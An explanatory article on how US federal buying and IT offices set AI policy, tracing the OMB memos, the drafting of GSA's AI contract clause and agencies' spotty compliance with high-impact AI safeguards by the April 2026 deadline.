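# When the Government's Technology Buyers Also Set Its AI Policy

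## Who buys, who runs and who regulates government AI

Public technology offices buy, run and oversee a government's computer systems. In many governments they also write the rules for the government's own use of artificial intelligence (AI). In the United States they include the White House budget office, the federal government's central purchasing agency, the chief information officers of federal departments, state technology departments and city IT departments. Few of them have any general power over private companies, but they decide what the government buys, on what terms, and how public employees may use it. A company that wants a government contract has to accept those terms. Regulation by contract means setting rules for AI through these purchasing terms instead of through general law.

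A buying office makes purchases for the government, while an IT office runs government technology or oversees the people who run it. Some governments put both offices in one department.

### Four jobs

When rules govern an organisation's use of software that can harm people, someone has to do four jobs: write the rules, buy the software, run it, and check that the people running it follow the rules.

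A fraud-detection tool reads claims and payment records and scores each claim, and staff hold back the high-scoring claims for investigation. If a private insurer buys the tool, the insurer also runs it. The state insurance department writes rules for every insurer in the state and checks whether they comply, and it has no stake in whether the vendor makes the sale. It is a regulatory agency, meaning a body with statutory power to make and enforce rules for firms or people, whether or not they sell to the government.

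When a federal benefits agency buys the same tool, the jobs fall to different people.

| Job | A private insurer's fraud tool | A federal benefits agency's fraud tool |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the rules | State legislature and insurance department | Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the president's budget office; the agency adds policies of its own |
| Buying | The insurer | The agency's contracting officers, sometimes through a contract that the General Services Administration (GSA), the central purchasing agency, has already negotiated |
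| Running | The insurer's claims staff | The agency's claims staff and IT office |
| Checking | State insurance department | The agency's Chief AI Officer, who sends reports to OMB |

An insurer that breaks the rules must answer to someone outside the company. At the benefits agency, however, the officials who check the tool work for the same agency head as the officials who wanted it, and all of them work for the president. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), an outside auditor that works for Congress, can examine the agency and publish its findings, but it cannot order the agency to stop using the tool.

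OMB issues the rules as memos, which bind federal agencies but do not directly bind private firms. *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025) presumes that fraud detection in government services is "high-impact" AI, the category for systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions with legal, material or safety effects on people. That presumption triggers extra safeguards inside the agency, but a claimant whose payment the agency stops by mistake cannot enforce them, because OMB wrote the memo to govern only agencies' own use of AI and to create no rights or obligations for the public. Any right she has to appeal in court comes from benefits law. The vendor has no duties under the memo until the agency writes them into the contract.

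OMB also excluded from the memo how agencies regulate other people's AI, but it included those agencies' own use of AI. A federal regulator that screens its own payments with the fraud tool therefore follows OMB's rules like any other agency, even as it writes rules for the firms it supervises.

### What buyers do and what regulators can do

A public purchase begins with a need, so the benefits agency's staff first work out what they want the tool to do and which risks worry them. OMB's memo on buying AI, *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), directs agencies to bring in people from several specialities at this point, likely including purchasing, IT, privacy, civil rights and law, and to make an early judgement about whether the use will be high-impact. Staff then do market research, finding out what vendors sell and, where they can, seeing the products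 work in conditions close to the agency's own.

The agency then issues a solicitation, often a request for proposals, which sets out the requirement and invites vendors to bid. Officials evaluate the bids against stated criteria, and OMB also wants them to test AI products as far as practicable. The agency and the chosen vendor then sign a contract that fixes the price, the term, who owns the data and what the vendor must let the agency inspect. *Want Accountable AI in Government?* (Johnson, Silva and Heidari, 2025) reports that in some cities every contract also needs approval in a public council meeting.

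Once the tool is working, the agency monitors it. OMB suggests regular evaluation, such as every quarter or twice a year. It requires agencies that run their own evaluations to use data they have defined themselves, which the vendor should not be able to see. For the fraud tool, the data could be old claims that investigators have already settled, so that staff can count how many honest claimants the tool flags. When the term ends, the agency renews the contract, looks for another vendor, or closes the contract out and recovers its data. OMB applied its 2025 purchasing rules to extensions of existing contracts as well as to new ones, after a delay of 180 days, so an old contract for a fraud tool comes under the new rules when the agency extends it.

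A regulatory agency can act without buying anything. After giving notice and taking public comment, it can make a rule that binds a whole industry, including firms that have never sold to a government. It can also demand records, open investigations, and impose penalties or ask a court to impose them. A buying office, like any customer, can withhold payment, end the contract or buy elsewhere. A vendor that loses the benefits agency's contract over a bad fraud tool can still sell the same tool to insurers.

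### The offices

OMB sits in the Executive Office of the President and prepares the president's budget, so agencies that need money have reason to follow its instructions. It also houses the Office of the Federal Chief Information Officer, the government's senior IT office. Russell Vought, the budget director, signed both of the 2025 AI memos, which were meant to change how government buys and uses technology. When the White House (2025) announced them, Greg Barbaccia, of the chief information officer's office, defended them by blaming slow adoption of AI on "unnecessary bureaucracy and outdated procurement processes".

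GSA buys on behalf of other agencies and negotiates the GSA Schedule, a set of standing contracts from which agencies can order commercial products without running a full competition each time. Its acting acquisition chief describes the current push to centralise federal purchasing as a return to the mission set out 77 years ago by the Hoover Commission, a postwar inquiry into the organisation of government (Wakeman, 2026, *GSA's centralization push is a return to its roots*). GSA's standard terms matter more as more purchasing goes through it, and in October 2026 it issued AI terms for new contracts ahead of formal rulemaking (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*).

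Every federal agency must name a Chief AI Officer to lead its use of AI and manage the risks. OMB gave agencies 60 days to fill the post. An agency head may give the title to an existing official, such as the chief information officer, if that person has significant expertise in AI. The officer promotes the adoption of AI, advises the agency head on AI investments, maintains the agency's public list of AI uses, decides how the agency identifies high-impact uses and oversees compliance with the rules on risk. The largest agencies must place the post at senior executive level and have an AI governance board, chaired by a deputy secretary or equivalent, with the Chief AI Officer as vice-chair.

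The White House has openly valued the Chief AI Officer's job of promoting AI above the job of overseeing it. In its fact sheet on the two memos, *Eliminating Barriers for Federal Artificial Intelligence Use and Procurement*, the officers become "change agents and AI advocates, rather than overseeing layers of bureaucracy". At the benefits agency, then, the person who checks the fraud tool may also run the agency's computers and have instructions to get more AI into use.

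States usually divide the work between a purchasing department and a technology department. In California these are the Department of General Services and the Department of Technology. State officials also work together through two national associations, one for purchasing officers and one for chief information officers. States often use the purchasing association for cooperative contracts, in which one state runs the competition and other states and local governments adopt the resulting contract, as the Federation of American Scientists' *How State Should Purchase AI to Ensure Accountable Use* (2026) explains. A county benefits office could therefore end up using a fraud detection tool under terms that officials in another state negotiated.

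Arrangements vary most among cities. Johnson and colleagues interviewed nineteen employees in seven unnamed cities. In some, IT staff vet every software purchase for quality and risk. In others, police, fire and school departments manage their own technology, and no one outside the department has to review a purchase. The sample is too small to show which arrangement is more common, but it does show that IT review can't be assumed and needs to be checked in each city.

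### Why AI policy landed with the buyers

A president or governor can instruct the agencies under them without waiting for a legislature. They can set rules for a benefits agency's fraud tool by memo, while a rule for private insurers needs a statute and usually a long rulemaking. Rules set by memo are just as easy to undo. Each of OMB's 2025 memos rescinded and replaced a 2024 memo on the same subject from the previous administration.

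Agencies don't always follow instructions, even on something as small as vocabulary. On September 29, 2026, President Trump signed an order, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026), directing all executive departments and agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of AI. More than two months later, some agencies were still saying AI, according to *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026). The statutes on the subject also still say "artificial intelligence," and only Congress can change them.

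Governments also buy much of their AI. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a privacy research and advocacy group, documented about 600 state AI contracts in 2023, with a median value of roughly $1 million, and the Federation of American Scientists has since counted more than 1,000 in California, Florida and Utah alone. These figures cover only purchases, so they don't show what share of government AI agencies build themselves. Contracts matter so much because a benefits agency that buys its fraud tool may never see the source code, the model or the data behind it. OMB tells agencies in that position to test the tool from outside, either by querying it and observing the answers or by giving the vendor test data and collecting the results. An agency that wants more access has to negotiate for it before signing the contract.

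The last reason is legal inheritance. US law had made budget and purchasing offices responsible for government computers decades before anyone worried about AI.

**The Brooks Act, 1965.** *Public Law 89-306* (1965) directed GSA to coordinate the purchase, lease and maintenance of computers for federal agencies, under the policy control of the Bureau of the Budget, which became OMB in 1970. Congress kept the jobs separate. Each agency decided what equipment it needed, the Commerce Department advised on standards, and the Bureau of the Budget settled disputes. GSA was not to "interfere with, or attempt to control in any way" agencies' use of their computers. If a benefits agency had obtained a computer through GSA in 1970 to screen claims, GSA would have had no say over which claims the agency rejected.

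The government never fully established a central buyer. Ten years later, in *Further Actions Needed to Centralize Procurement of Automatic Data Processing Equipment*, GAO blamed OMB, which did not read the law as requiring a single purchaser. GAO thought the legislative history clearly showed that the law required one. Agencies, for their part, complained that they needed GSA's permission to buy for themselves. "Industry liked the Brooks Act, agencies did not," a former GSA official told the trade magazine FCW in *Clinger-Cohen and the end of the Brooks Act* (2016).

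In the Clinger-Cohen Act of 1996, Congress repealed the Brooks Act, ended GSA's monopoly and made agencies and their chief information officers accountable for their own technology. The act also gave OMB authority to oversee how the whole government acquires, uses and disposes of technology, according to OMB's *Management of Federal Information Resources* (2000). FCW found that chief information officers at many agencies still had little say in major decisions, and in 2014 Congress passed another law to give them authority over all IT spending in their agencies.

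Congress also gave OMB something close to a sanction that year. Under *Title 40* of the U.S. Code, agencies' chief information officers rate major technology projects for risk. A project rated high-risk for four quarters in a row gets a formal review. If the rating is still high a year after the review ends, OMB must refuse any further development money until the agency fixes the causes, though the Defense Department is exempt from the refusal. The ratings have to reflect cost and schedule because the system grew out of worry about waste, so a fraud tool that arrived on time and on budget could earn a good rating while wrongly flagging thousands of honest claimants. The White House fact sheet promised that accountability for AI would "mirror the existing process for using government IT". That process has long been used to deal with late projects, but much less to deal with wrongful accusations.

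The *Advancing American Artificial Intelligence Act* (2022) requires OMB to develop a way to ensure that AI contracts follow its guidance on the use of AI, protect privacy and civil rights, and settle who owns and secures the data. Congress had already required that guidance in a 2020 law, the AI in Government Act, so OMB's two memos rest on statute as well as on the president's authority, although both laws leave most of the content to OMB. The 2022 act also requires agencies, other than the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies, to keep inventories of their AI uses and make them public as far as practicable. An outsider might learn from such an inventory that the benefits agency has a fraud tool. The contract provision lasts five years and expires in December 2027.

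## How a White House memo becomes a contract term

In July 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only large language models (LLMs, the kind of AI behind chatbots) that follow two "unbiased AI principles". The models must answer factual questions truthfully and admit uncertainty, and they must stay neutral instead of slanting answers toward "ideological dogmas" such as diversity, equity and inclusion. The order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, binds only agencies. To reach the company that trains a model, the rule has to pass through an OMB memo, each agency's purchasing policy, a contract clause, the main contractor and its subcontractors. Officials and vendors argued over the wording of the clause for nearly seven months, and the version that contractors now sign requires considerably less than the order did.

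### From the order to agency policy

Trump set one contract term himself. If an agency gives a vendor a reasonable period to fix a model that violates the principles, then ends the contract because the model still doesn't comply, the vendor pays to decommission the system. He left most of the rest to OMB, which had 120 days to issue guidance. Each agency then had 90 days to adopt procedures.

OMB issued the guidance, memo M-26-04, on December 11, 2025, and gave agencies until March 11, 2026 to update their purchasing policies. At a minimum, agencies must get from an LLM's vendor an acceptable use policy, a model or system card (the developer's description of a model, its tests and its known limits), guidance for users, and a channel for reporting answers that break the principles. OMB therefore lets vendors show compliance largely through documents. The memo expires in December 2027.

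The April 2025 memo on buying AI, M-25-22, covers all kinds of AI and mostly protects the government's interests as a customer. Agency contracts must bar vendors from training commercial models on nonpublic government data without the agency's explicit consent. Agencies must also guard against dependence on one vendor, for instance by securing the right to move their data elsewhere, and they should favour AI developed and produced in the United States. OMB gave them 270 days to update their purchasing procedures to comply.

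Officials at a benefits agency could have drafted their own contract language to meet the demands of the order and the memos. But agencies that order through GSA's standing contracts take GSA's terms, and GSA set out to put those demands into a single clause.

### One clause in three versions

GSA posted its first draft, nine pages long, on March 6, 2026, five days before OMB's deadline. The clause's number, GSAR 552.239-7001, places it in the General Services Administration Acquisition Regulation, GSA's supplement to the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the main rulebook for federal purchasing. GSA published a second draft on June 17 and the final text at the end of September.

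| Subject | Draft of March 6 | Draft of June 17 | Final text, mandatory from October 19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | All "Artificial Intelligence capabilities" | Contracts in which an LLM processes government data | Purchases in which an LLM is a material feature and handles government data |
| Licence | "Any lawful Government purpose" | Purposes defined in the contract | No reported change from June |
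| Neutrality | Two principles spelled out | Principles kept | "Reasonable efforts" toward accuracy and objectivity |
| Foreign AI | Banned, including components | Screening by risk | Foreign-control terms remain, with relief for fully open models |
| Flow-down | Contractor answers for every "Service Provider" | Terms pass to firms according to their role | Terms pass to subcontractors that handle government data |
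| Decommissioning costs | Vendor pays, no cap | Capped, after notice and time to fix | Capped at 25% of the affected order |
| Suspension | Until problems are resolved | Until problems are resolved | At any time |

The change in the clause's scope may matter most to the public, but it has had little attention. The March draft, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), took its definition of an AI system from the Advancing American AI Act, so it covered all kinds of AI. By June GSA had limited the clause to LLMs, and the law firm PilieroMazza noted an exception for AI embedded in common commercial products. Will reported that the final text expressly covers document and productivity tools with AI built in, and that it leaves out AI that contractors use internally and never deliver to the government. A benefits agency's chatbot therefore falls under the clause, but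 its fraud tool may well not if it scores claims with an ordinary statistical model. M-25-22 still applies to such a high-impact tool, but a contracting officer who wants testing rights or notice of changes for it has to write those terms separately.

In March GSA asked for an "irrevocable, royalty-free, non-exclusive license" to use the system for any lawful government purpose during the contract. It also wanted to bar the system from refusing requests because of the vendor's "discretionary policies", although vendors would not have to retrain a model to comply. Developers commonly forbid some uses in their terms of service and build refusals into their products, and this wording would have overridden those policies for federal users. Burr & Forman's law firm alert *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* notes that the draft came soon after a dispute between Anthropic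 and the Pentagon over similar words. By June GSA had dropped both the broad licence and the ban on refusals, according to Jenner & Block's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data Safeguarding Requirements*. The replacement licence covered only the work defined in the contract or order and features the vendor already sold commercially.

GSA took longer to give way on neutrality. In March it required contractors to make "commercial efforts" to ensure that a system was "a neutral, nonpartisan tool", and forbade them to "intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" into its outputs. The ban remained in the June draft. The final text instead requires contractors to use "reasonable efforts" to design, train and configure the model so that it prioritises accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity and acknowledges uncertainty, which roughly matches the order's first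 principle but omits its second.

Parts of the second principle remain in the clause. On request, contractors must hand over documentation and testing methods tied to the "unbiased AI principles", although GSA cut the list of those principles from the clause. The government can also still test models for "unsolicited ideological content". Will (2026) asked several commenters about this in *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause*. Corynne McSherry, legal director of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, accepted that models need testing for bias but did not know what the phrase meant, and feared that officials could use it to shut out content they had decided to call ideological. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, another advocacy group, thought an official could still try to "force the hand of a vendor",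 though with less room to do so than under the drafts. McSherry's worry has some force because the clause leaves the phrase undefined while strengthening the government's power to suspend. Under both drafts, the government could suspend a system until the vendor had dealt with the performance problems, whereas it can now suspend the LLM "at any time".

Vendors won more on the financial terms. Under the March draft, a contractor that lost its contract for breaking the neutrality principles owed reasonable decommissioning costs with no cap. The draft also left out the time to fix violations that Trump's order had promised. In June, GSA added notice, time to fix violations and a cap on the costs, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). Under the final cap of 25%, a vendor on a $1 million order would owe at most $250,000.

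GSA's right to test AI systems survived almost unchanged. From March onward, the agency reserved the power to run its own automated benchmarks on the version of the system its users actually have, which stops a vendor from submitting a specially prepared copy. The March draft also treated the benchmarks as government data that GSA need not disclose, and said the contractor "must provide" tools for running them. *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (Zava, 2026), a technology blogger's reading of the clause, explains that the final wording requires only "best efforts".

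The clause also covers changes to the model after the sale, a long-standing problem for software buyers that AI makes worse. Before replacing a model, the contractor must make reasonable efforts to give the agency side-by-side access to the old and new versions, for at least 30 days for a major version and 15 for a minor one. If a change makes the model markedly less truthful or weakens its safeguards, the contractor must report it within seven days of identifying it. Zava notes that this gives the agency no advance warning, since the period starts only once the contractor has spotted the change. If nobody checks for a decline, the period never starts, so the agency's own benchmarks could help detect one.

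Under the March draft, a contractor had 72 hours to report a confirmed or suspected security incident to the contracting officer and to CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, and then had to send daily updates until the incident was resolved. The final text requires a contractor to tell the contracting officer about a material violation of the clause within 72 hours, according to the law firm Wiley's alert *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. Under that wording, a contractor that discovers a subcontractor has trained a model on agency data would presumably have to report it, even if no outsider broke in.

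### The last link in the chain

A flow-down is a contract term that the main contractor must also impose on its subcontractors, which extends the rule to the company that may control the model. Letson, Fuentes and Delmare (2026) explained in *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* that GSA's June draft passed the requirements down the entire LLM supply chain to developers, operators, integrators and service providers, some of whom might have no part in the main contract.

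*Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) reports objections from Nvidia and Palantir. Nvidia argued that the clause would keep models that anyone can download out of federal contracts, because their developers have no relationship with the government, may never see its data, and cannot agree to the terms. Palantir, which sells a platform on which customers run other companies' models, called it "a fundamentally flawed and irrational assumption" that it could answer for models it did not control.

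Suppose a benefits agency buys a claims assistant from an integrator. If the integrator sends each question to a developer's hosted model, the developer receives claimants' details. If the integrator downloads an open model and runs it on its own servers, the model's publisher receives nothing. GSA's final text drops June's role-based definitions and defines a subcontractor as a supplier that processes, transmits or handles government data in connection with the contract. The hosted developer therefore has to accept the clause, but the publisher of the downloaded model does not, which leaves the integrator solely responsible for that model. The duty to "design, train, and configure" for accuracy then falls on an integrator that did not train the model and can reasonably do no more than choose it carefully and set it up well.

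Makers of open models got only part of the relief they wanted. GSA now distinguishes fully open models, whose developers publish the architecture, weights (the numbers a model learns in training), code and training data, from open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights but not the training code and data. Contractors need not pass the terms on foreign origin and control down to fully open models or to open-source components. This exception does not cover open-weight models, which include most of the well-known "open" models. It is unclear who would vouch for the origin of a downloaded model when its publisher is not a subcontractor. Perhaps the integrator must, but GSA has not explained this.

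### Who shaped the text

A GSA spokesperson called the agency "highly collaborative throughout this rulemaking process" and said the revised clause reflected that engagement by reducing duplicate compliance burdens, clarifying definitions and improving "commercial workability". The drafts partly support this account.

The best evidence is the phrase "government usage context". In March GSA excluded technical data such as token counts from the government's property unless the data contained such context, but it didn't define the term. A later version explained it through examples. At a GSA listening session in July, Jessica Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, proposed instead to test whether a record is tied to government use, whether it reveals how the government operates, and whether many records together could reveal this even if no single one does. GSA's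 final definition uses almost the same test. A log showing that a benefits agency had run thousands of queries about one chain of clinics in a week would probably count, because together the queries reveal an investigation.

Nvidia had told GSA that "obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship", and the final flow-down rule follows that principle for subcontractors. ACT (2026), a trade group for app developers, had asked GSA to exempt open-model developers that host no services. Another group, the Professional Services Council, or PSC (2026), commented in both rounds. It welcomed the June draft's narrower licence and protection of contractors' intellectual property, then asked for a phased timetable. GSA released the final text three weeks before it became mandatory. But if a required capability does not exist when the government awards the contract, the text allows the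 vendor to develop it on a best-efforts basis and offer something else in the meantime.

Large sellers had good reason to press their case. In its *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026), the Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement says its members account for a significant percentage of sales through GSA contracts. It argued that contractors who merely operate someone else's model "cannot as a general matter guarantee model neutrality" or stop commercial providers from having people review content. Four civil-society groups, including the Electronic Frontier Foundation and the Electronic Privacy Information Center, also attacked the neutrality requirement in a joint letter, so the change cannot be attributed to industry alone. Palantir wanted GSA to withdraw the rule altogether, but GSA did not.

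GSA has not published its reasons for each change, so the main evidence of a comment's influence is how closely the next draft matches it. The match is close for Tillipman's test and for Nvidia's principle. On neutrality, vendors, advocates and a law professor all pushed in the same direction, so nobody outside GSA can say whose objections influenced it. The law firm Alston & Bird sorted the public comments into six topics: data and intellectual property, commercial practice, neutrality, open models, scope, and human oversight with incident reporting. The reported comments came from the suppliers' side or from advocacy groups. All six topics concern the relationship between the government and its suppliers, and no version of the text gives a remedy to a claimant who gets a wrong answer from the agency's chatbot.

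### Binding now, codified later

GSA first tried to add the clause through a refresh of the GSA Schedule, the periodic update of the terms in its standing contracts. Sheppard Mullin's legal alert *GSA’s New Proposed “American AI” Clause for Schedule Contracts* (2026) called the draft surprising and noted that GSA had not used traditional rulemaking. Vendors had until March 20 to comment (Nextgov, *GSA proposes sweeping changes to Multiple Award Schedule program*, 2026). After objections, GSA moved the clause from Refresh 31 to Refresh 32 and extended the deadline to April 3 (GovWin, *GSA Delays Inclusion of AI Clause in Upcoming MAS Refresh*, 2026). In its notice, GSA (2026) described the posting as "a courtesy to industry" and promised to consider relevant comments, but did not promise a formal response.

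The second round looked much more like rulemaking. GSA published the June draft in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, allowed 47 days for comments, held listening sessions and received more than 75 comments. But *General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology* (2026), the notice that carried the draft, left open whether a "deviation and/or formal rulemaking" would come next, and GSA chose a class deviation.

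An agency makes a class deviation when it departs from its purchasing regulation for a whole class of contracts. Koses (2026), in *GSA Acquisition Regulation (GSAR) Class Deviations in Response to Executive Order 14275*, sets out GSA's procedure. GSA's top purchasing official approves the change by signing a memo. Contracting staff may use the new text immediately and must use it from a stated date. It stays in force until GSA rescinds it or writes it into the regulation. Formal rulemaking, with a full period for notice and comment, comes later, and GSA has set no date for rulemaking on the AI clause.

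Under section 1707 of Title 41 of the U.S. Code, an agency normally publishes a proposed purchasing rule that would significantly affect contractors, takes comments for at least 30 days, and only then puts the rule into effect. The agency usually explains in the final notice which objections it accepted and why it rejected others, and the rule enters the Code of Federal Regulations. GSA allowed 28 days for comments in the first round and 47 in the second, more in total than the statute requires. Contractors lost more from not getting an explanation. They can see, for example, that GSA set the liability cap at 25%, but not what evidence supported that figure or why the exception for fully open models leaves out open-weight ones. GSA also does not expect to post a marked-up comparison of the old and new regulations, and Koses's memo encourages readers to use AI tools to find the differences.

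In return, GSA had a binding clause seven and a half months after the first draft. Formal changes to federal purchasing rules can take far longer. Officials opened a case for a FAR rule on controlled unclassified information (sensitive but unclassified material) in 2017 and published the proposed rule in January 2025. AI models are often sold for less time than that. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, dated September 2025, was due for retirement on November 30, 2026. A rule on how much notice agencies get before a model is replaced would be of little use if it arrived five or six model generations later. GSA was probably justified in taking a quick route for the AI clause, at least for its terms on data and testing. But it could still have answered the comments in public when it issued the deviation, which would have taken a few weeks at most.

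Existing contracts also get the clause at different speeds. The contracting officer has discretion over whether to add it, and Koses's memo requires "appropriate consideration", meaning that the vendor should get something of value in return. For the Schedule, GSA planned to include the clause in Refresh 34 on November 6, 2026, after a webinar for vendors on October 26. Coverage of the clause through late November does not confirm that the refresh happened on that date.

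After a refresh, GSA sends all current contract holders the same amendment, called a mass modification. The law firm Bradley (2026) advised vendors in April that under the first plan they would have 60 days to accept, which was probably too little time for a company that had never listed the AI systems in its supply chain. GSA's contracting officers can grant exceptions but rarely do, and GSA can decline to extend the contract of a vendor that refuses. If GSA kept to both the November date and the 60 days, current holders have until early January 2027 to decide.

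### What a customer may ask of a commercial product

Palantir's broadest objection was that the clause clashed with "customary practices in the commercial market for AI technology". The argument has a legal basis in the Federal Acquisition Streamlining Act of 1994, in which Congress told agencies to prefer commercial products over ones built specially for the government. Congress also told them to limit the clauses in commercial contracts, as far as practicable, to those that a law or executive order requires and those that fit standard commercial practice. The FAR applies this preference to everyday purchasing. Congress wanted firms that normally sell to private customers to sell to the government too, and special government terms had kept many of them away.

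The phrase "as far as practicable" gives officials some latitude to depart from the preference. But a federal buyer who wants an unusual term in a standard clause needs a legal reason for it or has to show that other customers get something similar, while a private customer can ask for anything a vendor will agree to.

The AI clause contains terms of both kinds. The neutrality requirement comes from an executive order, which gives it a firmer legal basis than almost any other term in the clause. The ban on training models with government data is based on M-25-22 and, behind it, the Advancing American AI Act, and many AI vendors already make a similar promise to business customers. The March licence for any lawful purpose had neither kind of support. The neutrality order and the two memos did not require it, and vendors ordinarily limit how their products can be used, so its removal in June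 is what one would expect given the commercial preference.

GSA scaled back the order's neutrality requirement much more than the law required. Tillipman said the changes reflect "how unworkable this requirement is both technically and contractually". An executive order can make a term lawful even if a vendor cannot promise to meet it. A reseller cannot certify the political balance of a model it did not train, and an agency would struggle to prove a breach because two officials could read the same answer differently.

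Other terms are closer to commercial practice than the vendors' comments imply. Anthropic named a successor to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and gave commercial customers 61 days' notice before retiring it, about twice the 30-day window in GSA's clause for comparing major versions. Notice is a weaker promise than side-by-side access, but a developer on that timetable could meet GSA's term without changing much. Zava advises private companies to copy the evaluation window into their own contracts, but warns that they may lack GSA's bargaining power. If enough companies copy it, the window will become customary practice and the legal objection to it will weaken.

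GSA's demand to see how a system reaches an answer was further from ordinary practice. The March draft called for summaries of a system's intermediate steps, its reasons for routing a request to a particular model, and direct links to the sources it retrieved. In the final text, the requirement applies only to steps that the system performs and records, and GSA concedes in the clause that such a summary is "not a faithful explanation of the model's internal reasoning". That concession is sensible, because an auditor can use the record to see which documents a chatbot consulted before it gave a claimant bad advice, but should not treat it as an explanation of why the chatbot gave that advice.

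On one point, GSA has not moved toward commercial practice. Every draft of the clause overrides conflicting vendor terms, including the click-through agreements that users accept when they open a program. ACT had asked GSA to preserve vendors' standard terms, but GSA did not. Without the override, a benefits officer who clicks "accept" could agree to uses of claimants' data that the contracting officer had spent months excluding.

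Besides arguing over the FAR, vendors that dislike the terms can try to sell to the government outside GSA. Several companies warned that they might do so, and Palantir wrote that the June draft would reduce the value of GSA's contracts. The threat gives vendors some leverage, because GSA is trying to centralise federal purchasing and the clause covers only sales through GSA's own contracts. Ross Nodurft, executive director of the Alliance for Digital Innovation, an industry group, saw "many improvements" in the final text but still thought parts of it could keep technology companies out of the public sector.

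Even a contractor that accepts every term can give the agency only the control it has itself. If another company decides when to retire a model, the clause requires the contractor to tell the agency within five business days of learning of the retirement, and to make best efforts to provide the successor once it is available. A benefits agency that buys its chatbot through an integrator therefore depends on the developer's timetable, like the developer's other customers.

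## How the offices check the government's own AI

A contract clause binds the vendor, but the agency's own staff decide whose payments to stop and how much to trust the software. OMB covers agencies' use of AI in its other April 2025 memo, M-25-21. Under the memo, an agency lists its uses of AI, decides which are high-impact, and applies a set of safeguards to those. If a safeguard is missing, the agency has to waive it or stop using the AI. OMB writes the instructions and collects reports, but officials in the agency that wants the system make all of these decisions.

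### The procedure

OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) requires the use-case inventory kept by the Chief AI Officer to include tools in development, in trial, in full use and recently dropped, whether staff built or bought them. For twenty common office tasks, such as transcribing meetings, an agency can simply certify that it uses AI. Agencies leave out national security systems and most research. An agency may withhold an entry from the public version on legal grounds, but not to hide inefficiency or avoid embarrassment.

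The agency then decides whether each use is high-impact, which depends largely on whether the AI's output is "a principal basis" for a decision. OMB presumes that fraud detection and fourteen other kinds of use qualify, including medical diagnosis, face matching by police and federal hiring. An official can rebut the presumption by sending the Chief AI Officer a written explanation, which OMB can ask to see. The Chief AI Officer can reverse the official's decision at any time.

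OMB does not say who that official should be. It wants agencies to rely on staff "at the lowest appropriate level" to accept risk, and encourages them to pick people who answer for the programme's results. At the benefits agency, that could be the manager whose job is to catch fraud.

A high-impact label brings seven safeguards.

| Safeguard | What it means for the benefits agency's fraud tool |
|---|---|
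| Testing before deployment | Test the tool for the results it would produce in real use, and plan for the risks |
| Impact assessment | Record the purpose, data, costs and likely effects on privacy and civil rights; get comments from a reviewer who did not work on the tool; have an official sign to accept the risk |
| Monitoring | Keep checking for errors or unlawful effects, for instance after the vendor changes the model |
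| Training | Teach claims staff what the score means and when to doubt it |
| Human oversight | Keep people accountable and, where practicable, have a fail-safe against serious harm |
| Appeals | Give claimants a prompt human review and a chance to appeal, where appropriate |
| Feedback | Let staff and the public comment on the tool, where appropriate |

The reviewer works for the same agency as everyone else involved. The official who formally accepts the risk receives the reviewer's objections and can go ahead anyway.

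Only the Chief AI Officer can waive a safeguard, and only after a written assessment of the particular system. The officer must find either that the safeguard would make people less safe or less protected overall, or that it would unacceptably hinder critical operations. The agency reports the waiver to OMB within 30 days and publishes a summary, and the officer must certify each year that the waiver is still valid. Small, short pilots are exempt from the safeguards if the officer certifies them, although the agency should still apply the safeguards where it can.

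### The April 2026 deadline

Agencies had a year, until April 3, 2026, to put the safeguards in place or switch off any high-impact AI that lacked them. For its article *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, the trade news site FedScoop asked 28 agencies what they had done.

| Agency | What FedScoop found |
|---|---|
| Veterans Affairs | Filled in the safeguard fields for 90 deployed high-impact uses; moved four others back to pre-deployment or retired them |
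| Labor | Listed one high-impact use; said it had paused or ended anything that fell short |
| NASA | Said its one high-impact use had proper guardrails, while its inventory showed monitoring unfinished and no completed independent review |
| State | Retired one high-impact use; gave no information on appeals for the other two |
| Energy | Relabelled two deployed uses, both Microsoft Copilot products at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, as not high-impact |
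| Environmental Protection Agency | Relabelled a records system as not high-impact; its one deployed high-impact use had not met every requirement |
| GSA | Published an inventory that did not sort uses by risk |
| Transportation, Commerce, Justice, Health and Human Services, Homeland Security | Published no update |

Veterans Affairs had by far the most to do, and its 90 completed entries show that a large department could at least finish the paperwork by the deadline. But seven of the form's nine safeguard fields are multiple choice, so a reader learns that the department reports having tested a tool but not how often the tool was wrong. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on AI policy in the Biden White House, noticed that the department had published more in 2024 about how it protected veterans. FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* reports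 her view that officials might still be taking the same care without describing it.

That same spring, GSA was drafting a clause that would require vendors to provide documentation and submit to benchmarks, yet readers could not tell from the agency's own inventory which of its AI uses carried the most risk.

FedScoop found one waiver in use, at the Energy Department, for a Los Alamos National Laboratory tool that searches documents for lessons learned. The department's Chief AI Officer had waived the independent review. But the department also labelled the tool not high-impact, in which case it needed neither the review nor a waiver.

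Records across the wider government were also incomplete. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026), a think tank's analysis of the 2025 inventories, counted 445 high-impact uses among more than 3,600 entries. Over 85% of the high-impact uses already deployed were missing some of the required safeguard information. A blank field may mean that the agency skipped the safeguard, or only that it didn't fill in the form.

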